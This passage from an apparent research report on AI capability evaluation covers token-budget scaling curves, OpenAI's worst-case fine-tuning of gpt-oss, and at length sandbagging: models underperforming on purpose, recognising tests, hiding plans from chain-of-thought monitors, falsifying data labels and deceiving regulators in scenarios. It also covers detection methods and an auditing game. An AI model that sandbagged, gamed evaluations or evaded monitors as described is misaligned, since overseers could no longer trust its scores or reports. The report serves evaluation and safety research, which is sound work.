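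The audit relied on an AI model to extract these details and had usable full texts for only about a quarter of the papers. It covers academic research rather than pre-release safety tests, and a missing detail does not prove that the researchers elicited the model's capabilities poorly. But a reader who sees "AI fails at this task" usually cannot tell whether the model had tools or time to reason. By the audit's estimate, 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested.

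### Telling a plateau from a rising curve

AISI recommends reporting performance as a curve over computation instead of a single score. To draw one, evaluators run every attempt up to a high token limit and record when each success occurs. They can then work out what the score would have been at any lower limit. If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is only a lower bound.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, use a simple rule to decide whether a curve has flattened. They compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

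slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points from doubling the tokens, divided by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.301). It equals the number of points the model would gain from ten times as many tokens if it kept improving at that rate. McFadyen and colleagues count a slope below 1 as flat. A model that rises from 48% at 5 million tokens to 50% at 10 million has a slope of 2/0.301, or about 6.6, so it is clearly still improving.

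They tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each set of conditions. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and the scaffold used compaction. Two of the benchmarks came from AISI's cyber tests. One is a set of 71 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model breaks into a system to find hidden text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step network attack.

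| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Limit tested | Average gain beyond the usual budget | Curves at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | Mixed, with newer models generally improving for longer |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Mixed |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | Rising for all six models |
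| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | Flat for all six models |
| Capture the flag | Not given | 50 million | Not given | Rising for all ten models |
| The Last Ones | Not given | 100 million | Not given | Rising for three of five models |

The 1.3-point gain on TerminalBench looks small because the token limit was less than one and a half times the usual budget. At the same rate, ten times as many tokens would add about 9 points. Evaluators who looked only at the small gain could easily conclude that performance had levelled off when it was still rising.

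The rule is sensitive to chance. The capture-the-flag set gives 355 attempts per model (71 × 5), and two late successes are enough for a slope of 1.9, which counts as rising. FrontierMath has only 12 problems, so a single late success among 60 attempts gives a slope of 5.5. A "rising" or "flat" label therefore needs an uncertainty range, especially when the test set is small.

A flat curve can also have several causes. On The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. UK AISI had earlier found that an older checkpoint of Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens. Time limits, caps on the number of steps and poor summaries can also flatten a curve, and a different scaffold might make it rise again.

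Feedback also affects how much models gain from repeated submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam, these added 25.2 points when the scaffold reported whether each answer was correct, but 9.3 points when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was correct, even when the model had no feedback to identify which one. This scoring suits an attacker who can check the answers, but overstates what other users would get.

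### What larger budgets revealed in cyber tests

The best evidence of gains from larger token budgets comes from cyber tests. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) describes experiments with the security company Irregular. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, and newer models gained more than older ones.

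At the 50-million-token limit, these runs cost AISI about $10 each on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60, but the total adds up over many tasks and repeats. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This figure is high at small budgets, where few attempts succeed, and falls as the budget grows. Eventually it rises again, because the extra money goes to attempts that will fail anyway.

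The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible one for measuring what an economical attacker would do. But a well-funded attacker determined to get into one particular system may spend more, so evaluators who stop at that budget have not found the upper limit of what the model can do.

AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, found that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The frontier trend among models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit. Evaluations with a small token budget can therefore underestimate both each model's ability and the progress between models.

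Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

A larger token budget does not remove the coverage gap. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had nearly perfect success rates on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even with 2.5 million tokens. The longest task was 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours is already an extrapolation. The results also may not apply to other subjects. AISI thinks extra computation helps most where agents can check their own work, as in programming and hacking. On HealthBench, all the models levelled off early.

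### Turning a curve into a safety margin

When evaluators cannot afford the budget an attacker might have, they can extend the curve and add the predicted gain to the score. Suppose the invented model completes 5 of its 50 tasks at a cost of up to $1 each and 10 of them at up to $10 each. Its score has risen from 10% to 20%, a gain of 10 points for ten times the spending. If the slope stays the same, the score at a budget of c dollars per task is

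20 + 10 × log₁₀(c/10).

An attacker who spends $1,000 per task has 100 times the evaluators' budget. That is two tenfold increases, so the safety margin is 20 points and the predicted score is 40%. The model would reach the 50% threshold at $10,000 per task.

The slope is estimated from only five tasks, the ones the model completed after the first dollar. If the 50 tasks are a random sample, five successes out of 50 give a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 22 points for the true gain.

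| Spending per task | Slope of 3 points | Slope of 10 points | Slope of 22 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (tested) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $100 | 23% | 30% | 42% |
| $1,000 | 26% | 40% | 64% |
| $10,000 | 29% | 50% | 86% |

At $1,000 per task, the central estimate is comfortably below the threshold, but the upper estimate is well above it. A cautious developer would use the upper estimate and could also pay for the larger test, which would cost at most $50,000 for one attempt at each task. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, because attempts 100 times as long may not fit into a testing window of a few days.

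The straight line is an assumption. Scores cannot exceed 100%, so every curve eventually flattens, but a low-scoring model may first improve faster as a larger budget lets it solve a cluster of similar tasks. Prices also change, and if the cost of running the model falls to a tenth, $100 will buy what $1,000 bought during the test. The margin covers only extra computation with the same scaffold and weights, so evaluators need a further allowance for better scaffolds and fine-tuning.

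### Estimating the limit from other models

Evaluators can also look at what many developers have achieved with similar models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examine how well a model can perform after post-training, given the computation used in its initial training. They used results on six benchmarks from about 5,000 existing models and over 2,000 that they tested themselves.

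For each benchmark, they estimate a boundary that 98% of models with a given amount of training computation should fall on or below. They assume it has the form

q(z) = y₀ + L × σ(a + βz),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used in the initial training, and σ is again the logistic function. The boundary starts near y₀, rises as computation increases and levels off at y₀ + L. When fitting it, Zhang and colleagues penalise a boundary that is too low for a model 49 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the curve up towards the best models without letting a few outliers determine it. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimated boundary was 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems.

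Testing thousands of models is expensive, so they also developed a way to choose models that reduce uncertainty about the curve while covering different amounts of training computation. About 20% of the full evaluation budget gave nearly the same boundaries, and 5% was enough on the GPQA and MUSR benchmarks. This budget covers testing other models to find the boundary, so the saving does not apply to testing a new model.

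Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next, up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 points of the intended 98%. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, newer models scored above the predicted boundary more often than intended because the boundary had moved upwards.

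In a separate analysis by model size, the estimated boundary on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. The early figure was therefore not a lasting limit for small models. Some of the rise may have come from training later models of that size with much more computation, rather than from better methods.

By design, about 2% of models exceed the boundary, so it is also not a maximum. Someone with stolen weights can try many kinds of fine-tuning and needs only one to work unusually well. Zhang and colleagues note that the true boundary could be higher if an underrepresented kind of model does better. All the scores come from standard tests of general skills, and many companies do not disclose how much computation they used. The method is probably most useful to safety evaluators as a warning. If a new model scores far below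 what others with similar training have reached, evaluators have reason to suspect poor elicitation or sandbagging.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. After the release, it could not withdraw the weights or stop anyone from retraining the models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the attempt.

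The researchers assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing requests, then used reinforcement learning to improve its performance in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They compared the results with those of other open-weight models and of OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework.

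In biology, the fine-tuned model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused and partly because it could search the web. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four benchmarks and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On separate tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model had not refused the tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too soon. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Supervised training and two ways of using extra attempts each added no more than 4 points.

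Wallace and colleagues also extended the curve for repeated attempts at professional-level hacking challenges, and estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each challenge to complete 75% of them. They thought a well-funded group working offline could manage this, for instance when searching published code for flaws, but that it would probably deter an attacker trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

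According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" in either field. This is stronger evidence than a test of the released version would have been, because a skilled team with the original training tools had tried to make the model more dangerous. It is most convincing about what attackers with fewer resources than OpenAI could do.

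Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some capability. Their training data was small and left out important skills, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not add back the dangerous material that OpenAI filtered out of the initial training data. They also did not fine-tune the other open-weight models, so the comparison understates what attackers could already do with those models. People can also keep trying new methods on gpt-oss for as long as copies exist.

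METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's report. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. METR was also not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, or a biology company that retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result.

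METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, while METR counted eight as implemented, including five of the urgent ones. In response to the review, OpenAI corrected a version of the laboratory-protocol test that had overstated performance, added training data closer to that test, and published results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing. The test was important because o3 had already surpassed experts on the other three biology benchmarks METR considered.

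The remaining urgent recommendation was to give clear criteria for classifying a model as "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not disclose them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can therefore see how far OpenAI raised the model's scores but cannot check how close those scores came to the thresholds.

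## How deliberate underperformance defeats a capability bound

OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss produced a capability bound only if the model did its best. If a model deliberately underperforms, or sandbags, its score may stop rising at a level it chose rather than at the limit of its ability. The zero-success formula, the time horizon and the token-budget curve also assume full effort, so the bounds they give are unreliable if the model sandbags.

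### Forms of sandbagging

A developer can train a model to do badly on certain tests, for instance to avoid the safeguards that a capability threshold would trigger. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) add in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that developers could do this by accident. Training meant to erase dangerous knowledge may only suppress it, and training that discourages open refusals may teach a model to give poor answers instead. Nobody intends the underperformance in these cases, so "deliberate" describes it only loosely, but it makes the capability bound just as wrong.

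A user or operator can also tell a model to underperform. This form of underperformance is the easiest to study because researchers can compare scores with and without the instruction.

A model may underperform on a test because doing so serves a goal it is pursuing. For example, it may fail deliberately after reading that a high score will lead its developer to retrain it.

A model with the same motive could also underperform during training, which researchers call exploration hacking. If the model never attempts the successful approach, reinforcement learning has nothing to strengthen, so evaluators could miss the skill even with permission to fine-tune. Training on worked examples is less vulnerable, because the model does not have to find the approach itself.

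Refusals also hide capability, but evaluators can see them and correct for them. On one OpenAI test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 scored 65%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the score rises to 83.8%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, if refusals and deliberately incomplete answers count as successes. Evaluators can't correct for sandbagging this way because a deliberately wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer, and counting every wrong answer as a success would give every model 100%.

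Low effort is usually a habit that better prompting fixes. It becomes sandbagging if, unlike an ordinary error, it depends on what the evaluators will do with the score. Researchers therefore measure sandbagging by comparing two conditions. *Propensities Please* (2026), for example, instructs a model to sandbag and gives it data-analysis questions with and without a note that they belong to a dangerous-capability evaluation. The comparison works only if the model tries in the condition without the note. Otherwise, the paper notes, evaluators are measuring how far the model falls short of a capability they may not know.

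### Why more failures cannot settle the matter

Let D be the full record of a model's outputs under test. To compare two explanations of D, evaluators can use the likelihood ratio:

P(D | capable and hiding) / P(D | incapable)

By Bayes' rule, the test multiplies the odds that the model is hiding the capability, rather than lacking it, by this ratio. If a hiding model produces each output with the same probability as an incapable one on every test input, the ratio is 1 whatever D contains, and the odds stay the same however many attempts are made.

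Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can break into a server. Before testing, they assign a 50% probability to the model being incapable, 45% to it trying and succeeding in 1% of attempts, and 5% to it being capable but hiding it perfectly.

| Possibility | Before testing | After 299 failures | After 3,000 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable | 50% | 87.4% | 90.9% |
| Capable and trying | 45% | 3.9% | Under 0.1% |
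| Capable and hiding | 5% | 8.7% | 9.1% |

The first 299 failures cut the total probability that the model can break in from 50% to under 13%, but further failures can never bring it below 9.1%. The probability that the model is hiding its ability rises, because each failure makes it less likely that the model is capable and trying. To lower the total further, the evaluators need other evidence about whether the model has a reason to hide its ability and whether it would be good at hiding it.

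The 299 failures put a 95% upper limit of just under 1% on the success rate under test. That limit applies to deployment only if the model behaves there as it did in the test. Suppose the model recognises the test and hides on a share h of attempts, and tries on the rest. If its success rate in deployment is p, its success rate under test is (1 − h)p, so the failures show only that

p < 1% / (1 − h).

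If h is 50%, the limit on p doubles to 2%. If h is 90%, the limit is 10%, and if h is 99%, the failures rule out nothing.

This calculation assumes that h is the same for every task. A model that recognises every hacking test and no biology test might have an average h of 50%, but its failures on the hacking tests would be no evidence that it can't hack.

### Recognising a test

A model that hides its capabilities selectively has to know when to hide them. Evaluators usually measure evaluation awareness by having another AI model read the chain of thought and find the share of samples in which the tested model mentions being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, this share rose from 2% to 20.6% over a single training run. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* distinguishes two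 kinds of awareness. GPT-5 reasoned about how the evaluators would grade it in 48% of samples, and recognised a test of its honesty or ethics in 14%.

Later figures, including some from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), vary widely:

| Model | Setting | Samples with stated awareness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 checkpoint | Apollo's comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol | 43% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same comparison | 16% | OpenAI |
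| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's comparison with GPT-6 Astra, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same comparison and effort | 41.1% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulation of employees' coding work | 2.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | The same simulation | 9.6% | OpenAI |

These numbers do not form a trend. Apollo got 43% for GPT-5.5 in one comparison and 27.7% in another, so the choice of tests, checkpoint and reasoning effort must matter a lot. Realism seems to matter too. The simulated coding work, which OpenAI built from real employee tasks, produced far less stated awareness than Apollo's scenarios, though still more than the 0.76% in the original conversations.

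The counts also miss any awareness that a model leaves out of its written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol's low rate could mean that it recognises fewer tests or mentions them less often. Transformer suggests that Astra's true rate may be higher than measured, because Astra writes down less of its thinking than earlier models. None of these percentages can therefore serve as an upper limit on h.

A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported less deception in samples where the model voiced awareness of being tested, which suggested that it behaved better when it knew about the test. Apollo Research repeated the analysis and found that differences between test environments explained the pattern. Within most environments, there was no significant link between voiced awareness and deception, and in one, deception was more common when the model voiced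 awareness.

### Choosing a score and keeping up the pretence

To sandbag well, a model must also know what score to aim for. Too low a score can expose it. On four-option questions, random guessing gets about a quarter right, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) points out that anyone who does significantly worse must know the answers and be avoiding them. The score must also fall below the relevant threshold, which developers do not always publish. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was completely wrong about its purpose in about 70% of samples. A model this confused about what evaluators are measuring would struggle to pick a useful target score.

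The model then has to fail convincingly. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that the small model Llama-3-8B favoured certain answer positions when told to underperform, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. Larger models have had trouble failing at code on purpose. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes models that said in their chain of thought that they would underperform but then wrote correct programs. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise showed no sandbagging on an OpenAI software benchmark even when told to sandbag, but GPT-6 Astra did sandbag on it.

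To defeat the bound, a model must fail consistently across runs, although it usually starts each run with no memory of the others. A model that could break into a server every time would have to fail deliberately on about 99.8% of attempts to have even a 50% chance of producing 299 failures in a row. Evaluators can also reword the task or test a closely related skill, and look for inconsistent results.

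Finally, the model has to keep the plan out of its chain of thought. OpenAI measures a related skill by giving a model a problem and an arbitrary rule for its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the rule 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. UK AISI ran its own version and measured 48% for Sol and 93% for Astra. Both organizations found that controlling the reasoning gets harder as it gets longer.

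### Instructed and trained cases

An early paper, *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024), showed that leading models of the time, including GPT-4, could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities when told to, while keeping up their scores on general tests. The researchers also fine-tuned models to hide particular skills unless the input contained a password.

Password-locked models are useful for studying sandbagging because researchers can enter the password and see what the model can do. Taylor and colleagues trained some to imitate a weaker model, and a second team could not reliably identify them from their answers. This shows that behavioural tests can miss hidden capability, but not that a model would choose to hide it, because these models were trained to underperform and may have no concept of sandbagging.

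By 2026, models could underperform on instruction and leave little trace. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra 400 questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, with three samples per question. When told to sandbag, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then ran a sandbagging monitor on their reasoning for the questions they had answered correctly without the instruction but incorrectly with it. When the models were also told to avoid detection, the monitor flagged nearly all of these questions for Sol, but fewer than 11% for Astra. On the software benchmark, it flagged none of Astra's.

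The first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did worse. It caught almost no sandbagging on WMDP from either model, even though it had access to the models' answers and actions as well as their reasoning. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

This is an unusually frank admission from a developer about its own released model, but it concerns what Astra can do when told to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests with explicit instructions. Telling Astra only that a monitor would read its reasoning did not make its sandbagging harder to detect. But in a separate hacking test, the same kind of notice led Astra to write much less reasoning, though nobody had asked it to hide anything. A score of 68.9% is also still high enough to exceed a threshold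 of, say, 60%.

### A weaker bound for models that hide badly

Hiding a capability takes skill, so evaluators can test for that skill. If a model fails at hacking and is also bad at faking failure, its hacking failures are probably real.

Suppose a monitor flags a share r of deliberately wrong answers and never flags an honest error. Each unflagged wrong answer multiplies the odds that the model is hiding a capability by 1 − r. Based on the specialised monitor's results on WMDP, that factor is close to 0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and more than 0.89 for GPT-6 Astra. At a factor of 0.89, forty unflagged wrong answers would together multiply the odds by about 0.01 if the monitor's misses were independent, but a model that keeps signs of deliberate failure out of its reasoning on one question will probably do so on the next.

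So a clean result from the specialised monitor is good evidence that Sol was trying but weak evidence that Astra was. For Sol, it also matters that someone runs the specialised monitor, because OpenAI's ordinary one would have missed the sandbagging. The argument has to be made again for each model, even though OpenAI published these two system cards only eight weeks apart.

Astra probably can't hide deliberate underperformance that requires long reasoning, such as planning a believable failure over a multi-day task. OpenAI asked it to solve mathematics problems secretly while doing programming work, choosing problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that saw its reasoning and actions detected this every time. But picking a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question takes much less thought. UK AISI estimates that Astra can solve, without writing out any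 reasoning, mathematics problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warns that the Astra figure may be inflated because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

A model could also sandbag on tests of its ability to hide. OpenAI checked for this by asking models to make their reasoning more or less revealing during a monitoring test. Sol's results barely changed. Astra could make its reasoning less revealing but not more, so it could not make itself look easier to monitor than it was, which is mildly reassuring. If the ability to hide grows gradually, evaluators should also be able to detect it before models can conceal it. However, the jump from 16.1% to 60.9% in control over reasoning suggests that the growth may not be gradual enough.

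### Sandbagging without instructions

Deliberate underperformance matters most for a bound when nobody told the model to fail. The clearest cases come from scenarios that give the model a reason to fail. In the joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, OpenAI's o3 read in a document that a high chemistry score could prevent its deployment, and decided to answer six of ten questions wrongly. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 would sandbag to avoid losing capabilities when this helped it achieve a long-term goal. These cases are only partly spontaneous, because the researchers supplied the incentive and sometimes the goal.

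The wording of a goal can greatly affect how often a model deceives. In a test where GPT-5 could falsify measurements to stop regulators from closing an organisation, it did so in 3% of runs with a mildly worded goal and 21% with a forceful one. Safety training also matters. Across 24 environments, a version of GPT-5 without it acted deceptively in 28% of cases, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary version. These figures cover deception in general rather than deliberate underperformance specifically, but they suggest that when evaluators ask for versions without safety training to get past refusals, those versions may be more likely to deceive them.

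More recent tests have mostly found no spontaneous sandbagging. When Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly, its accuracy did not drop. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 in internal use and found no instances of sandbagging. But Sol deliberately did bad work in a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, falsifying data labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000.

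One reading of this record is that spontaneous sandbagging is rare. Most capability tests give a model no obvious reason to fail, and the known cases came from scenarios that researchers built to provoke them. Models that underperformed also tended to say so. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* suggests that strategic motives may be especially likely to show up in the chain of thought. Anthropic similarly thought a model was unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it, so for Claude Opus 4.6 it had an AI model check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations for sandbagging and refusals.

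Successful sandbagging would also produce a clean record. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that developers should not count on models continuing to announce their plans, and that the method would fail just when the danger became serious. Confirmed cases include only those that somebody detected, so they can't show how many others went unnoticed.

The first reading is more convincing for models up to about GPT-5.6 Sol. They had poor control over their reasoning, so a model that sandbagged often would probably have revealed it somewhere in thousands of transcripts. For GPT-6 Astra, the choice between the readings depends much more on whether one thinks the model has a motive to sandbag, because a clean transcript is such weak evidence that it didn't. Transformer reported that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" by the decline in how much chains of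 thought reveal, and said that the company's safety strategy has no good substitute for them. Apollo had three days to test Astra, with visible reasoning for two of them. It found little misbehaviour but considered this weak evidence either way, because the window was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

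## Methods for detecting and reversing deliberate underperformance

Evaluators who suspect sandbagging can try to detect it, or try to remove it and measure the model again. Removing it is enough to bound a capability, because the reason for the first low score no longer matters once evaluators have the correct score. Detection is still useful because a model that hides one skill may be hiding others.

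| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the chain of thought | Reasoning from test runs | Runs that mention holding back | Raw reasoning text | The model leaves its plan out |
| Statistics on the answers | Answers to many questions | A score or pattern that honest failure would rarely produce | Black-box | The model imitates a weaker one |
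| Measuring internal activity | Activity in the network during the test | A score for deception | White-box | Harmless habits raise the score |
| Adding noise to the weights | Randomly altered copies of the model | A rise in the test score | The weights | Honest models sometimes improve too |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Worked examples, or a way to score attempts | A new test score | Permission to fine-tune | Poor examples, or a model that resists |

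### Reading the chain of thought

METR found that AI monitors that read a model's chain of thought detect complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough for a monitor to notice that it had done so. Monitors are less reliable when a model can underperform without much reasoning or invents a false explanation. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cites an experiment in which leading models evaded such monitors 16% to 36% of the time while sandbagging, by fabricating their reasoning.

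To measure how much a monitor misses, evaluators need transcripts where they already know what the model was doing. METR had begun to rely on AI monitors without such transcripts to check them against. Its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) contains manually reviewed agent transcripts, including examples of reward hacking and sandbagging, and a large set of harmless runs for comparison. A monitor based on GPT-5, which METR later used on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, caught 79% of the dataset's artificial sandbagging examples.

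Suppose evaluators put the probability that a model sandbagged at 5%, and the monitor finds nothing. If it catches 79% of real cases and never flags an honest model, the probability falls to

(0.05 × 0.21) / (0.05 × 0.21 + 0.95) = 1.1%.

The 0.21 is the share of sandbagging that the monitor misses. It comes from artificial examples, and a model that sandbags for its own reasons may write less about it. If the monitor catches only 20% of real cases, the same clean result lowers the probability only to 4.0%. The last column of the table uses 11%, roughly the highest share that OpenAI's specialised monitor caught on multiple-choice questions when GPT-6 Astra had instructions to sandbag and avoid detection.

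| Probability before the review | After a clean result, if the monitor catches 79% | If it catches 20% | If it catches 11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| 50% | 17.4% | 44.4% | 47.1% |

False alarms weaken a positive result much more than a clean one. If the monitor also flags 10% of honest models, the chance that an unflagged model is sandbagging rises only from 1.1% to 1.2%. But with a prior of 5%, a flagged model has only a 29% chance of being a sandbagger, so someone still has to read the transcripts.

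### Scores below chance

The idea that a score below chance indicates hidden knowledge comes from psychologists who assess people suspected of faking an impairment. On 50 questions with two possible answers, someone who is guessing has less than a 1% chance of getting 16 or fewer right. A score that low is strong evidence of faking, but few people who fake score that low.

*Below-Chance Blindness*, a preregistered 2026 study, tested whether three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) would score below chance when told to underperform. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics). The study repeated the questions under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 answers in total. Random guessing would get about 10% right. When told to underperform, none of the models scored significantly below that in any subject,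 and the lowest of the 12 scores was 15.6%.

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction to underperform and gave the same answer as before to at least 61% of the questions in every subject. But they could avoid correct answers when told to choose the least likely option, with Qwen scoring as low as 2.4% and Phi as low as 3.0%. When told to underperform, Llama favored options E and F regardless of which answer was correct, so its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

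The follow-up study rotated the answer options on 2,000 questions to check whether Llama was choosing answers by position or by content. When told to underperform, Llama chose E 51.2% of the time with the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. In the rotated version, it got 72.1% of questions right when the correct answer was E and 4.3% when it was A. A stricter question-by-question comparison was inconclusive, because Llama kept the same letter after the rotation on only 37.3% of questions, and the researcher had set 50% in advance as the threshold for showing that it was choosing by position.

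Evaluators could look for this kind of bunching with little effort, since they need only the answers. But it appeared clearly in one small model under an explicit instruction, and nobody knows how often honest models under pressure produce it. A more capable model could choose plausible wrong answers by their content and leave no such pattern.

Below-chance scores are even less useful for the tests that matter most. A model that deliberately scores 40% to stay under a 50% capability threshold never comes near chance. In a hacking task, guessing almost never works, so chance is close to zero and a score can't fall measurably below it.

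### An auditing game with five models

The most thorough trial of these methods is an auditing game published in December 2025 by Taylor and colleagues from UK AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. A red team of three or four people built five model organisms, which are models trained to show a behaviour so that others can test ways of detecting it. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

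The red team password-locked two models, Cedar and Oak, to make them sandbag. Each had to score at least 10 points higher on at least one test when its input contained the password or other trigger. The three honest models had to stay within 5 points of the models they came from. The red team could also give any model odd but harmless habits to provoke false alarms.

The tests covered general reasoning, programming, hard science questions, noughts and crosses, and 78 hacking puzzles. The blue team received the model weights and transcripts, plus a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, that it knew to be honest. It could not compare the five models it was testing with one another, because real evaluators would usually have only one. To win, it had to assign at least 90% probability to each sandbagger and at most 50% to each honest model, with evidence that a referee found clear enough.

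In a practice game with simpler models, the blue team had 40 person-hours. It caught one of two sandbaggers, grew moderately suspicious of the other and raised no false alarms. In the final game, it had 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, then another 80 with permission.

| Model | What it was | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, before training | With training allowed |
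|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger that imitated Llama-3.1-8B on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on the hacking puzzles only, with Baobab's habits | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives and repeated the answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest copy of Llama-3.1-8B, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

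The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, which is worse than chance. In its first report, the team wrote, "we are confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The team's probabilities likely exaggerate how suspicious it was, because the rules rewarded confident answers.

Reading transcripts missed deliberate underperformance and also raised false suspicions. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts because the red team had trained it on a weaker model's outputs, which made its mistakes look natural. An AI agent that helped with the analysis treated Baobab's score of 49.9% as a possible sign that the model had picked a target. The team also suspected Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed, but Yew was a weak model whose padded size had led the team to expect more.

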